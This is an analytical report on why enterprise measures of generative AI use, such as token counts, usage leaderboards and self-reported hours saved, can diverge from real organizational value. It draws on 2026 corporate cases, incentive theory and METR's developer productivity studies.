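# Why enterprise AI productivity metrics diverge from organizational value

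## What companies count and what they want to know

Companies pay for generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, hoping to get more or better work from their staff. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest of parallel surveys in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, reports that 69% of businesses now use AI of some kind. To judge whether the spending is worthwhile, managers look at metrics such as the number of employees who use a tool, the hours they save or the cost of each task. These metrics can be excellent even when the company's results have barely changed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of the people McKinsey surveyed say AI has made them more productive, but only 37% see any contribution to their organization's operating profit.

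The personal gains may be imaginary, or they may be real but never reach the company's accounts, or reach them in amounts too small to notice. Telling these possibilities apart requires a clear idea of the steps between an employee's work and the accounts.

### From licences to profit

A company first buys inputs, such as licences and tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text, about three quarters of a word each, that suppliers use to measure and bill AI use. Employees' use of the tool, and any hours it saves them, count as activity. Activity leads to output, such as finished tasks, documents or code. Output that passes the organization's own quality check is accepted output. Downstream outcomes, such as a sale, a repeat complaint or an employee's decision to stay, come after the task is done. Financial results (revenue, cost and profit) come last.

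A proxy is a quantity that a company tracks in place of the result it wants, because the proxy is easy to count. Licences, tokens, hours saved and finished tasks are all proxies. The company wants organizational value, which is what it gains from the work minus all the costs of getting it. The gains can be revenue, quality, lower risk or, for a hospital or a public agency, results for its mission. For most firms, financial results come closest to organizational value, but they don't quite match it, since a lower risk of being sued, for example, may not show in the accounts for years.

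Consultants draw similar chains. McKinsey's *From promise to impact* has five layers, from bottom to top: technical performance (error rates, response times, token costs), user adoption, operational measures such as rework, strategic outcomes such as customer retention, and financial impact. Each layer has a different owner, from data scientists at the bottom to the finance department at the top. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the people who see usage rise usually don't see its financial results.

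Suppose a company buys its 100 support agents a tool that drafts replies to customers. The inputs are 100 licences and a monthly token bill. Sixty agents use the tool, which cuts the time they spend on a reply from eight minutes to six. The team's output rises by 20%, from 10,000 closed tickets a month to 12,000. But the share of sampled replies that pass review falls from 90% to 80%, because agents send drafts without reading them closely. Accepted output therefore rises from 9,000 tickets to 9,600, or less than 7%. Whether those customers stay with the company depends on much besides the replies. The financial return depends on what the company does with the extra capacity. If the additional 2,000 tickets came from a backlog, the gain lasts only until the backlog is cleared. After that, the agents have spare time, and the company pays for the software on top of an unchanged payroll.

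A count can also understate a tool's value. A tool that helps agents explain a fix properly might slow the average reply but save the customer from writing again, and a manager who watches only handling time would cancel it. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed three software teams at a large IT consulting firm and found a similar discrepancy. AI made no difference to the number of lines of code they committed, but their throughput in story points rose by 59.1%. Story points are a team's own estimates of how much work a piece of software takes, so they are also a proxy, and teams can inflate them.

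A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the AI tool contributed in any of these cases, because other things may have changed at the same time. The support team's employer, for example, may have fixed a bug that month, leaving easier tickets. The tool's contribution is the difference between the value produced with it and the value that would have been produced without it. Nobody can observe that second value, the counterfactual, so it has to be estimated from people, teams or periods that did not use the tool.

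### The indicators in use

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) gives an unusually detailed list of what companies track. The researchers, at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organizations in seven countries. They held at least one structured, hour-long interview with each company and also used internal reports and other documents that the companies supplied. To qualify, a system had to be live, in steady use for at least three months, extendable to other teams, and the source of a quantified benefit. The appendix lists 39 indicators that companies reported for at least one deployment, covering 12 business functions. The table sorts these indicators by their place on the chain.

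| Function | Activity | Output | Accepted output | Downstream outcome | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Average handle time | Share of inquiries that never reach a human agent | Share of those inquiries that AI resolves | Customer satisfaction score | Headcount reduction |
| Sales | Time saved; speed of finding leads; tool adoption | – | – | Conversion of prospects into customers | – |
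| Engineering | Development time; task speed | Team size against output | Code quality score | New products | – |
| Marketing | Time from briefing to launch | Scale of personalization | – | Click-through and conversion | Content production cost |
| Legal and compliance | Review and drafting time | Documents processed | Accuracy of retrieved information | – | – |
| Procurement | Processing time | – | – | Waste and stock-outs | Cost of goods sold |
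| Finance operations | Speed of clearing backlogs | – | Processing accuracy | – | Staff and cost savings |
| HR and recruiting | Screening time; overall recruiting efficiency | – | – | Candidates who become successful hires | – |
| IT operations | – | Staff per system | Issues technicians resolve alone | – | Operating cost |
| Field service | Data gathering time | – | Issues resolved within the agreed time | – | – |
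| Healthcare | Documentation time | – | Accuracy of billing codes | – | Time until payment |
| Insurance | Claims processing efficiency | – | – | – | – |

Some of these placements are debatable. Time from briefing to launch, for instance, measures speed, but a faster campaign may also win sales. The list shows the range of indicators but not how common each one is, since a single deployment was enough to include an indicator. Even so, the indicators are concentrated in the early links. Fifteen of the 39 sit at activity, and nearly all of those concern time or speed. Six are financial, covering costs, staffing and how quickly payment arrives, but none measures revenue or profit. Only customer support has an indicator in every column. In its row, the share of inquiries that never reach a human agent looks similar to the share that AI resolves, but the two can diverge because a customer who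 gives up in frustration raises only the first.

Pereira and colleagues write that many teams "default to a narrow set of efficiency-focused metrics", often headcount reduction, and overlook quality, customer value and revenue growth. Most of the companies in their sample treated AI as a matter of productivity or cost. The few with a revenue figure differed, in the researchers' view, because they had measured revenue. The researchers chose these deployments partly because someone had quantified the benefit, so the average company probably measures less.

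Because the sample includes only successful projects, it cannot show how often AI deployments succeed, as the researchers acknowledge, and it is weak evidence about why they do. Every project whose development method the researchers could identify had proceeded in small iterations, but projects that failed elsewhere may have done the same. The claim that organizations with clear indicators before deployment are more likely to demonstrate value has the same problem, because supporting it requires a comparison with organizations whose projects failed. The researchers did ask about earlier failures, and 61% of the projects followed one, but those accounts come from people who later succeeded.

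Most of the figures are also the interviewees' own, and some are hard to interpret. One retailer's use of AI to personalize marketing emails is reported as a 40% increase in purchase intent and a 20% increase in purchases. But the executive is quoted as saying that 40% went to the site and "probably 20% purchased something", which are shares of recipients rather than increases. The methodology dates the interviews between August 2025 and February 2026, while a later chapter puts data collection a year earlier. It is therefore unclear which generation of tools the figures describe.

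How common each kind of metric is would be a question for a representative survey, and a clearly representative one is hard to find. The nearest substitute is Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a poll of 801 decision-makers by a business school's research group and a marketing consultancy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, the respondents hold senior posts at firms that employ over 1,000 people and take in $50 million or more in revenue. Of these leaders, 72% said that their organization formally measures the return on generative AI. A follow-up question went to the 748 whose organizations measure it at all:

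| How the organization measures the return | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Employee engagement or productivity, such as clicks or hours used | 47% |
| Profit or loss specific to generative AI | 46% |
| Throughput or efficiency gains | 42% |
| Spending linked to indicators of business goals | 36% |

So these large companies look at more than clicks, or at least their leaders think they do. The 46% deserves some caution, because a profit figure specific to generative AI requires an estimate of what profit would have been without it, and ticking a survey box doesn't show that the company had one. Measurement can be much thinner further down the hierarchy. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 58% of the software practitioners who responded used no objective metric of size, productivity or quality. Story points were the most common metric, at 19%,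 and under 3% counted lines of code.

### Why the early links are popular

Companies have good reasons to measure AI use and time saved, and one is that the figures arrive quickly. Token counts come with the supplier's bill (some companies rank employees by them), and a manager can see shorter handling times within days. In *The hidden ROI of AI*, Ammanath and Rowan (2026) write from their experience at the consultancy Deloitte that early returns often take the form of freed capacity and faster cycles. John Graham, a finance professor at Duke University and co-author of a survey of nearly 750 executives, told Fortune (2026) that he sees some delay before AI affects revenue.

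Changes in early metrics are also easier to attribute to one tool. If drafting a reply takes six minutes instead of eight, the drafting tool is probably the reason. But if fewer customers cancel this year, the reason might be the tool, a price cut, a better product or a competitor's mistake.

Ordinary variation, or noise, can also hide an effect. As a rule of thumb, comparing two groups of equal size takes about 16σ²/δ² observations in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the reply tool cuts handling time by 10%, and the standard deviation of handling times equals their average, the company needs about 1,600 tickets with the tool and 1,600 without. The hypothetical support team closes that many in little more than a week. If the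 tool also cuts cancellations by 10%, from 2% of customers a month to 1.8%, detecting the change takes roughly 75,000 customers in each group, which many companies don't have.

This is a reason to doubt McKinsey's claim that "AI impact is fully measurable", though it may be true of very large firms. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer that found effects on sales ranging from nothing detectable to 16.3%, but the retailer had millions of users and products. A firm with 3,000 customers cannot measure sales effects this way, however disciplined its managers are.

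Researchers, like managers, are tempted to measure activity or output. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14 studies of AI and software developers' productivity. Nine measured how long a task took, four the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) and one the lines of code. Even a careful experiment using these measures provides evidence only about an early step between AI use and organizational value.

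### How to tell what a tool changed

The most reliable way to estimate the counterfactual is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. The support team's employer could draw lots among its agents. Because only luck separates the two groups, the company can use the agents without the tool to estimate how the others would have done without it, and can attribute to the tool any later difference too large for luck to explain. Software firms call this an A/B test. It can still go wrong. For example, if agents with the tool share useful drafts with colleagues who don't have it, the tool's effect will look smaller than it is.

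Often it's too late to assign the tool at random because some offices already have it. The usual fallback is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. If agents in the adopting offices went from 100 closed tickets a month to 120, while agents elsewhere went from 90 to 98, the adopters gained 20 and the others gained 8, so the estimated effect is 12 tickets. The subtraction removes anything that affected all offices equally, such as the season or a new product. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If management gave the tool first to offices that were already improving, the estimate is too high. The assumption is more believable if the two groups moved together in the months before the tool arrived.

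In both designs, people who receive the tool don't always use it. Comparing users with non-users is usually misleading, because the keenest or quickest agents may be the ones who try it. It is safer to compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, which gives the effect of access. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect (ITT). From the ITT, researchers can calculate the local average treatment effect (LATE), which is the effect of use on people who use the tool because they were offered it. If access raises output by 6% on average and 60% of those offered the tool use it, the effect of use is 6% divided by 0.6, or 10%.

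The division is valid only if access has no effect except through use of the tool. If the licence came with a training course that improved everybody's replies, part of the 6% comes from the course, and 10% overstates the tool's effect. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses the tool. If 10% of them do, the offer has raised use by 50 percentage points instead of 60, and the estimated effect of use is 12%.

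If a company pays for a licence for every agent, the 6% is the figure to compare with the cost. The 10% describes only the agents who chose to use the tool. The other 40% would not necessarily see the same result, since they may have chosen not to use it because it does little for the kind of tickets they handle.

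## Usage and token counts as targets

Token use is easy to count, and in early 2026 some large technology companies let it become a score. Employees competed to use as many tokens as possible, which Silicon Valley called "tokenmaxxing". By summer, several of the same companies were capping use. Much of the public information about this comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees, so it helps to note which details the companies have confirmed.

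### Leaderboards and their admirers

Meta's chief people officer told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* describes the expectation as AI usage instead. The State of AI, another news site, agrees with Munis, so Meta probably did ask for impact. But an employee who wants credit for AI-driven impact has to show some AI use first, and use is much easier to show than impact.

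In April The Information reported, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, that a Meta employee had used company data to build an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, including 281 billion by the top user. That user averaged about 108,000 tokens a second, so nobody can have read more than a small fraction of the text. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, the top user's tokens would have cost Meta $1.4 million, though large customers may pay less. AI agents are programs that work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and some employees reached high totals by leaving them running for hours.

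The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the report appeared, and Meta told Fortune that it had not asked the employee to do so. No one has shown that Claudeonomics was company policy, but The Information also reported that Meta had a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

Meanwhile, executives were praising high token consumption. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He did not explain why he chose half of salary. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said of his best engineer's token spending, "Keep doing it. No limit." Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells tokens and has its own leaderboard, said in May that he was excited to see what "tokenmaxxing startups" would do, according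 to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026).

Some Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard, the Financial Times reported in May (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the newspaper they thought managers were watching anyway. The Financial Times also reported a target for 80% of developers to use AI every week. Amazon said in a statement that it does not require teams to use AI and monitors tokens only to understand costs and efficiency (Tech Newsday, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*). Both accounts may be accurate, because a target for the whole workforce does not order any one developer to use AI, although developers whose managers have to meet the target may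 treat it as a requirement.

Amazon scrapped the leaderboard, KiroRank, in the last week of May, judging by the dates in Rogelberg's *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that employees had inflated their token use and that this had cost the company money. Amazon confirmed the closure but said that a group of employees had created the ranking and that it was never an official tool. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company now prefers "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This metric is harder to inflate than a token count, but it still measures use.

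### The bills and the retreat

Uber had also encouraged its engineers to use AI as much as possible and ranked them on their usage. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already." The interview dates this to "just a few months into 2026". The better-known figure of four months comes from later reports, such as *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). None of these accounts gives the size of the budget.

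An overrun does not prove waste. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. More telling is what Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May when asked about the connection between AI use and useful features for customers: "that link is not there yet". He allowed that engineers might be shipping more, but he could not trace it to the usage figures, and he is better placed to do so than any outsider.

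The bills grew because consumption rose faster than prices fell. The consultancy Bain reports that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption "grew by 4.5 times". Spending therefore rose by a factor of 2.25 if that means 4.5 times as many tokens, or 2.75 if it means an increase of 450%, as some press reports have it. Jue Wang, a partner at Bain, told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". Her example was $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

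Yet Bain also puts token spending in software engineering at only 1% to 2% of staff costs. Companies were probably frightened by how fast the spending was growing. A bill that doubles every two months is 64 times as large after a year, so spending that started at 1% of staff costs would reach 64%. Some of the spending was also hard to defend. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio from the consultancy Accenture in which a big source of token use is people converting PDFs into slides.

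Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg. Meta told staff in a June memo that it would limit their token use, The Information (2026) reported. According to The State of AI, Meta expected internal AI costs in the billions for 2026 and planned formal token budgets for 2027. Publicly, a Meta spokesperson said only that controlling these costs was a priority. Bosworth had already changed his tone in an April memo, writing that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T and Walmart among the other companies that restricted use.

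Analysts disagree about how far the trouble spread. *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes research by SemiAnalysis, a firm that talked to more than 50 companies. SemiAnalysis concluded that the press had greatly exaggerated the trouble. The article cites data from customers of Ramp, a spending-management company. The top 1% of those customers spend about $90,000 per employee a year on AI, while the median customer spends $136. SemiAnalysis blames the Meta and Uber cases on bad incentives and lax management.

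Even so, most of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had set hard limits. An aerospace and defence manufacturer allowed $250 a month per person, and the software firms Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. A travel technology company started at $200 but went up to tens of thousands of dollars for some roles. In McKinsey's much larger survey, according to MarketScale, only one participant in five said their organization had constrained AI use because of cost. The gap may be because SemiAnalysis recruited partly at an AI conference, since companies that barely use AI have nothing to cap.

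By August, Naga was writing that the tokenmaxxing era was ending. Uber had quadrupled the number of employees who used the most advanced AI tools while lowering its cost per token, partly by changing the default model and reusing text that the model had already processed. But Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga did not say whether Uber's total computing use had risen or fallen. Cost per token is also a proxy, since the total bill can rise even when each token costs less.

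Amazon returned to the subject on October 27 in a memo to its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shows that senior engineers call metrics such as token use and code changes "deeply flawed" in the memo and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity. They still keep the metrics, however. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo tells managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using AI effectively, and to check that heavy use at the 90th percentile brings matching gains in delivery. An engineer who finds that AI does not help with a job should document why, and managers should treat this as a finding, not a failure. Amazon is trying to use the metrics as measures again instead of targets, although its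 goal of having more than 80% of developers use AI each week fits poorly with that.

### Why rewarding a count changes what it means

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one of his cases, an insurance company hoped its staff would pay claims accurately but tracked complaints and returned cheques. Customers complain about underpayment but rarely about overpayment, so new employees soon learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr mostly blamed managers, who like simple, "objective" figures and reward the behaviour they can see. A company that hopes for better products but praises high token counts is making the same mistake.

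Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Roytburg quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Before anyone rewards token use, a high count may be a fair sign of ambitious work, because long and difficult jobs use many tokens. Once a high count earns a reward, people can reach it without doing that work, and the manager can no longer tell from the count who did what.

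Honest employees can cause losses too. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which models workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A simplified version of their model that leaves out risk is enough here.

Suppose an engineer puts effort e₁ into work that the company counts, such as getting AI to write code, and effort e₂ into work that it does not count, such as checking whether the code is any good. Each unit of e₁ brings the engineer a reward b₁, in money or status. Each unit of e₂ brings b₂, which comes only from the engineer's own motivation. The total effort costs the engineer

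½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, both tasks draw on the same time and attention, so doing more of one makes the other harder.

The engineer increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, b₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and b₂ = e₂ + γe₁, and solving them gives

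e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂)/(1 − γ²)
e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁)/(1 − γ²)

Let γ = 0.5 and b₂ = 2. If b₁ = 1, then e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 2, so the engineer does only uncounted work. If the company raises b₁ to 2, both efforts become 1.33. The dashboard shows AI use rising, but the company has gained 1.33 units of counted work and lost 0.67 units of uncounted work. Value falls if a unit of e₂ is worth more than twice a unit of e₁. That threshold is lower once the company subtracts the cost of the tokens and any bonus. If the additional use is padding, e₁ is worth nothing and the reward is a pure loss.

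Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it, and that sometimes a plain salary is best. The argument assumes that people do some unmeasured work of their own accord, because otherwise incentives would have nothing to crowd out. This seems a safe assumption for software engineers, many of whom care about good code.

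Caps can also distort work, since they reward a low count. SemiAnalysis found employees drafting in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which did not count towards their token budgets, before passing the final task to a metered tool. The token count falls whether this is sensible thrift or a waste of an expensive employee's time. One large US airline instead ties token spending to projects. A project with expected revenue of $10 million might receive a total budget of $1 million, and the team decides how much of it to spend on tokens. The team then has to weigh tokens against other ways of getting the work done, but it also has a reason to make optimistic revenue forecasts.

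### The case for usage targets

An unused licence costs money and produces nothing, so a company that has bought the tools needs people to try them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing unhealthy, but he also told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* gives two further reasons for rewarding use: employees become more skilled and comfortable with the tools, and thousands of people experimenting may discover valuable uses no manager would have thought of. Colleagues can copy a good idea, so a company may rationally want more experimentation than each employee would choose alone.

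The multitask model allows for this argument. If practice with AI makes the uncounted work easier, perhaps because an engineer learns to use it to write thorough tests, γ is negative. A reward for use then raises both kinds of effort. The table keeps b₂ at 2 and varies the reward for the counted work.

| Reward b₁ | e₁ if γ = 0.5 | e₂ if γ = 0.5 | e₁ if γ = −0.5 | e₂ if γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
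| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

Supporters and critics of usage targets can therefore both be right, depending on how long people have used the tool. In someone's first weeks, an hour of experimenting may make much of their other work easier. A year later, another hour probably teaches them little and takes time from something else. A usage target makes most sense as a temporary measure for new users.

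The form of a target also matters. A weekly-use target gives employees no reason to go beyond the threshold, whereas a leaderboard rewards every additional token. But a single pointless request can meet a weekly-use target, so it is more useful for starting a conversation, as in Amazon's advice about the 10th percentile, than as proof that anyone has learned anything.

### Whether heavier users get better results

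Amazon's memo makes the most direct claim that usage counts are informative. It states that the input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that this should continue for some time. As Tilo quotes it, the memo attributes the correlation to higher delivery on the teams that have embraced AI most, and to people who are "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" falling behind. The second explanation is partly circular, because a team whose output metrics are not increasing will seem to be falling behind on those metrics regardless of the tool's effect. Tilo gives no figures for the correlation.

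Even a strong correlation between token use and output would not show that more tokens produce better work, because employees choose how much to use. At a hypothetical firm, 50 experienced engineers each ship six features a quarter and use 100 million tokens a month, while 50 newer colleagues each ship three and use 20 million. Even if AI adds nothing to anyone's output, the heavy users still ship twice as much. A manager who attributes the difference to tokens will urge the newer engineers to use five times as many, which will only increase the bill. Heavy use can also look less productive than it is, if struggling engineers use AI most or people pad their counts.

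Strong performers may be among the heaviest users. Bain reports that the top 5% of users at a company often consume more tokens than the other 95% combined, and the enthusiasts it describes include chief architects, senior engineers and star salespeople. Such people probably stood out before they had AI. When use is this concentrated, a company's total token count mostly reflects a few employees and is a poor guide to how the rest work.

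Bosworth's example has the same problem. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If that is accurate, the tokens were a bargain, because roughly doubling the cost of an engineer pays off once the value of the work more than doubles. But this is one executive's estimate for one person, whom he singled out for being the best, so it is weak evidence of what an average engineer would do with the same budget.

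A company could find out with a randomized trial, for example by giving a higher monthly cap to teams chosen by lot. Many companies introduced caps in 2026 and could have run such a trial then. The public accounts of Amazon, Meta and Uber don't include one.

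## Reported time savings and measured time

Hours saved sound closer to money than tokens do, because a company already knows what an hour of work costs. But nobody can clock the time that a task would have taken without AI, so these figures usually start with a guess. An employee remembers how long a task took with AI, guesses how long it would have taken otherwise, and reports the difference. The company then multiplies by headcount and wages:

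claimed saving = (guessed time without AI − time with AI) × number of employees × cost per hour

If 1,000 employees say that AI saves them 26 minutes a day, and an hour of their work costs £25, the claimed saving is about £2.4 million over a year of 220 working days.

The figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes from the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). For three months at the end of 2024, 20,000 government employees had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. A survey near the end asked them to estimate their average daily saving by choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes and averaged the answers of 7,115 respondents. It then converted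 the result to 13 days a year per person. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* gives the saving as the equivalent of 1,130 people's work for a year, which matches 13 days for each of 20,000 people if a working year has 230 days.

This last step applies the survey answers to everyone with a licence, including people who did not reply and may hardly have used the tool. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas the usage data suggest that about a fifth of licence holders went 30 days at a time without using it. Counting "more than an hour" as exactly 60 minutes, on the other hand, lowers the average. A minister told the UK Parliament (2025) that the experiment had used a "robust methodology", but that description is generous because the time saving rests on one multiple-choice question. The Government Digital Service was more careful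 and advised readers to consult other research on the value of such savings.

### How the guess goes wrong

A small error in guessing how long a task would have taken without AI can cause a large error in the reported saving, because the saving is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose a briefing takes 40 minutes with AI and would have taken 50 without it. A user who guesses 60 overestimates that time by 20% but reports a saving of 20 minutes, twice the true saving.

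Users can also misjudge how long a task takes with AI. A user may count the minute it takes to produce a draft and forget the time spent writing the request, waiting and checking the result. One official interviewed for the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had to go back over Copilot's results to see whether they were relevant, and felt that doing the job by hand would have been better. A survey that asks about an average day also relies on people's memory of weeks of work, and a report that took ten minutes instead of two hours is easier to recall than several failed attempts at a chart.

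Even an accurate saving is worth the employee's wage only if the freed time goes into work that the company would have paid for.

### A trial that compared belief with measurement

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested such guesses in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

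The developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24% across 246 tasks, and afterwards they thought it had cut them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Suppose a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% will guess that the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. On a survey of hours saved, that developer would report a gain of about 30 minutes instead of a loss of 19.

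The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with actual completion times for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with AI. They also reported the completion times themselves, task by task, and the researchers could compare many of these reports with screen recordings. But the developers misjudged how the time they spent with AI compared with the time the same work would have taken without it.

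The 74 recordings usable for a detailed breakdown help explain the lost time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI (4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why developers thought it saved time, since easier work can feel faster.

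The measured slowdown is now dated. It comes from experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that METR (2026) gives as 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

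### Developers who would not work without AI

METR published that interval in a February 2026 update, along with results from a second experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
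| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. But METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks most likely to show it. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

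An experiment can miss a large time saving if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the experiment finds no saving.

The study also had smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Based on conversations with participants, METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

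In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated an overall speed-up of 6% from the published data. The estimate rises to about 20% assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. The higher figure gives a sense of how much the missing data could matter, but reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted.

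METR also tried estimating time savings without asking users to guess. It collected records of 5,305 sessions from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, a coding agent. An AI model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. METR divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent, which gave factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

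The researcher who ran the analysis regards these speed-up factors as a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases with a human estimate, the model's time estimate was longer than the human's. Staff who estimated their own speed-up for a few days' work also gave lower figures than the model, so an automated estimate can be even more favorable than a self-reported one. The sessions also exclude work staff did without the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

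### Speed and value in a survey of technical workers

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. For value uplift, the factor by which AI raises the value of a person's work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected value to rise less than speed, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

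METR has doubts about the largest claims. It looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold value uplift on two or more questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. It is suspicious of two more, whose accounts did not fit its sense of what agents can do. Another did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects that this increased output without raising value tenfold. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

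METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

The survey used an unrepresentative convenience sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while METR staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. The median respondent retrospectively estimated a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. Both findings could be true because the people and the work were different, but the developers in the trial would also have reported a gain.

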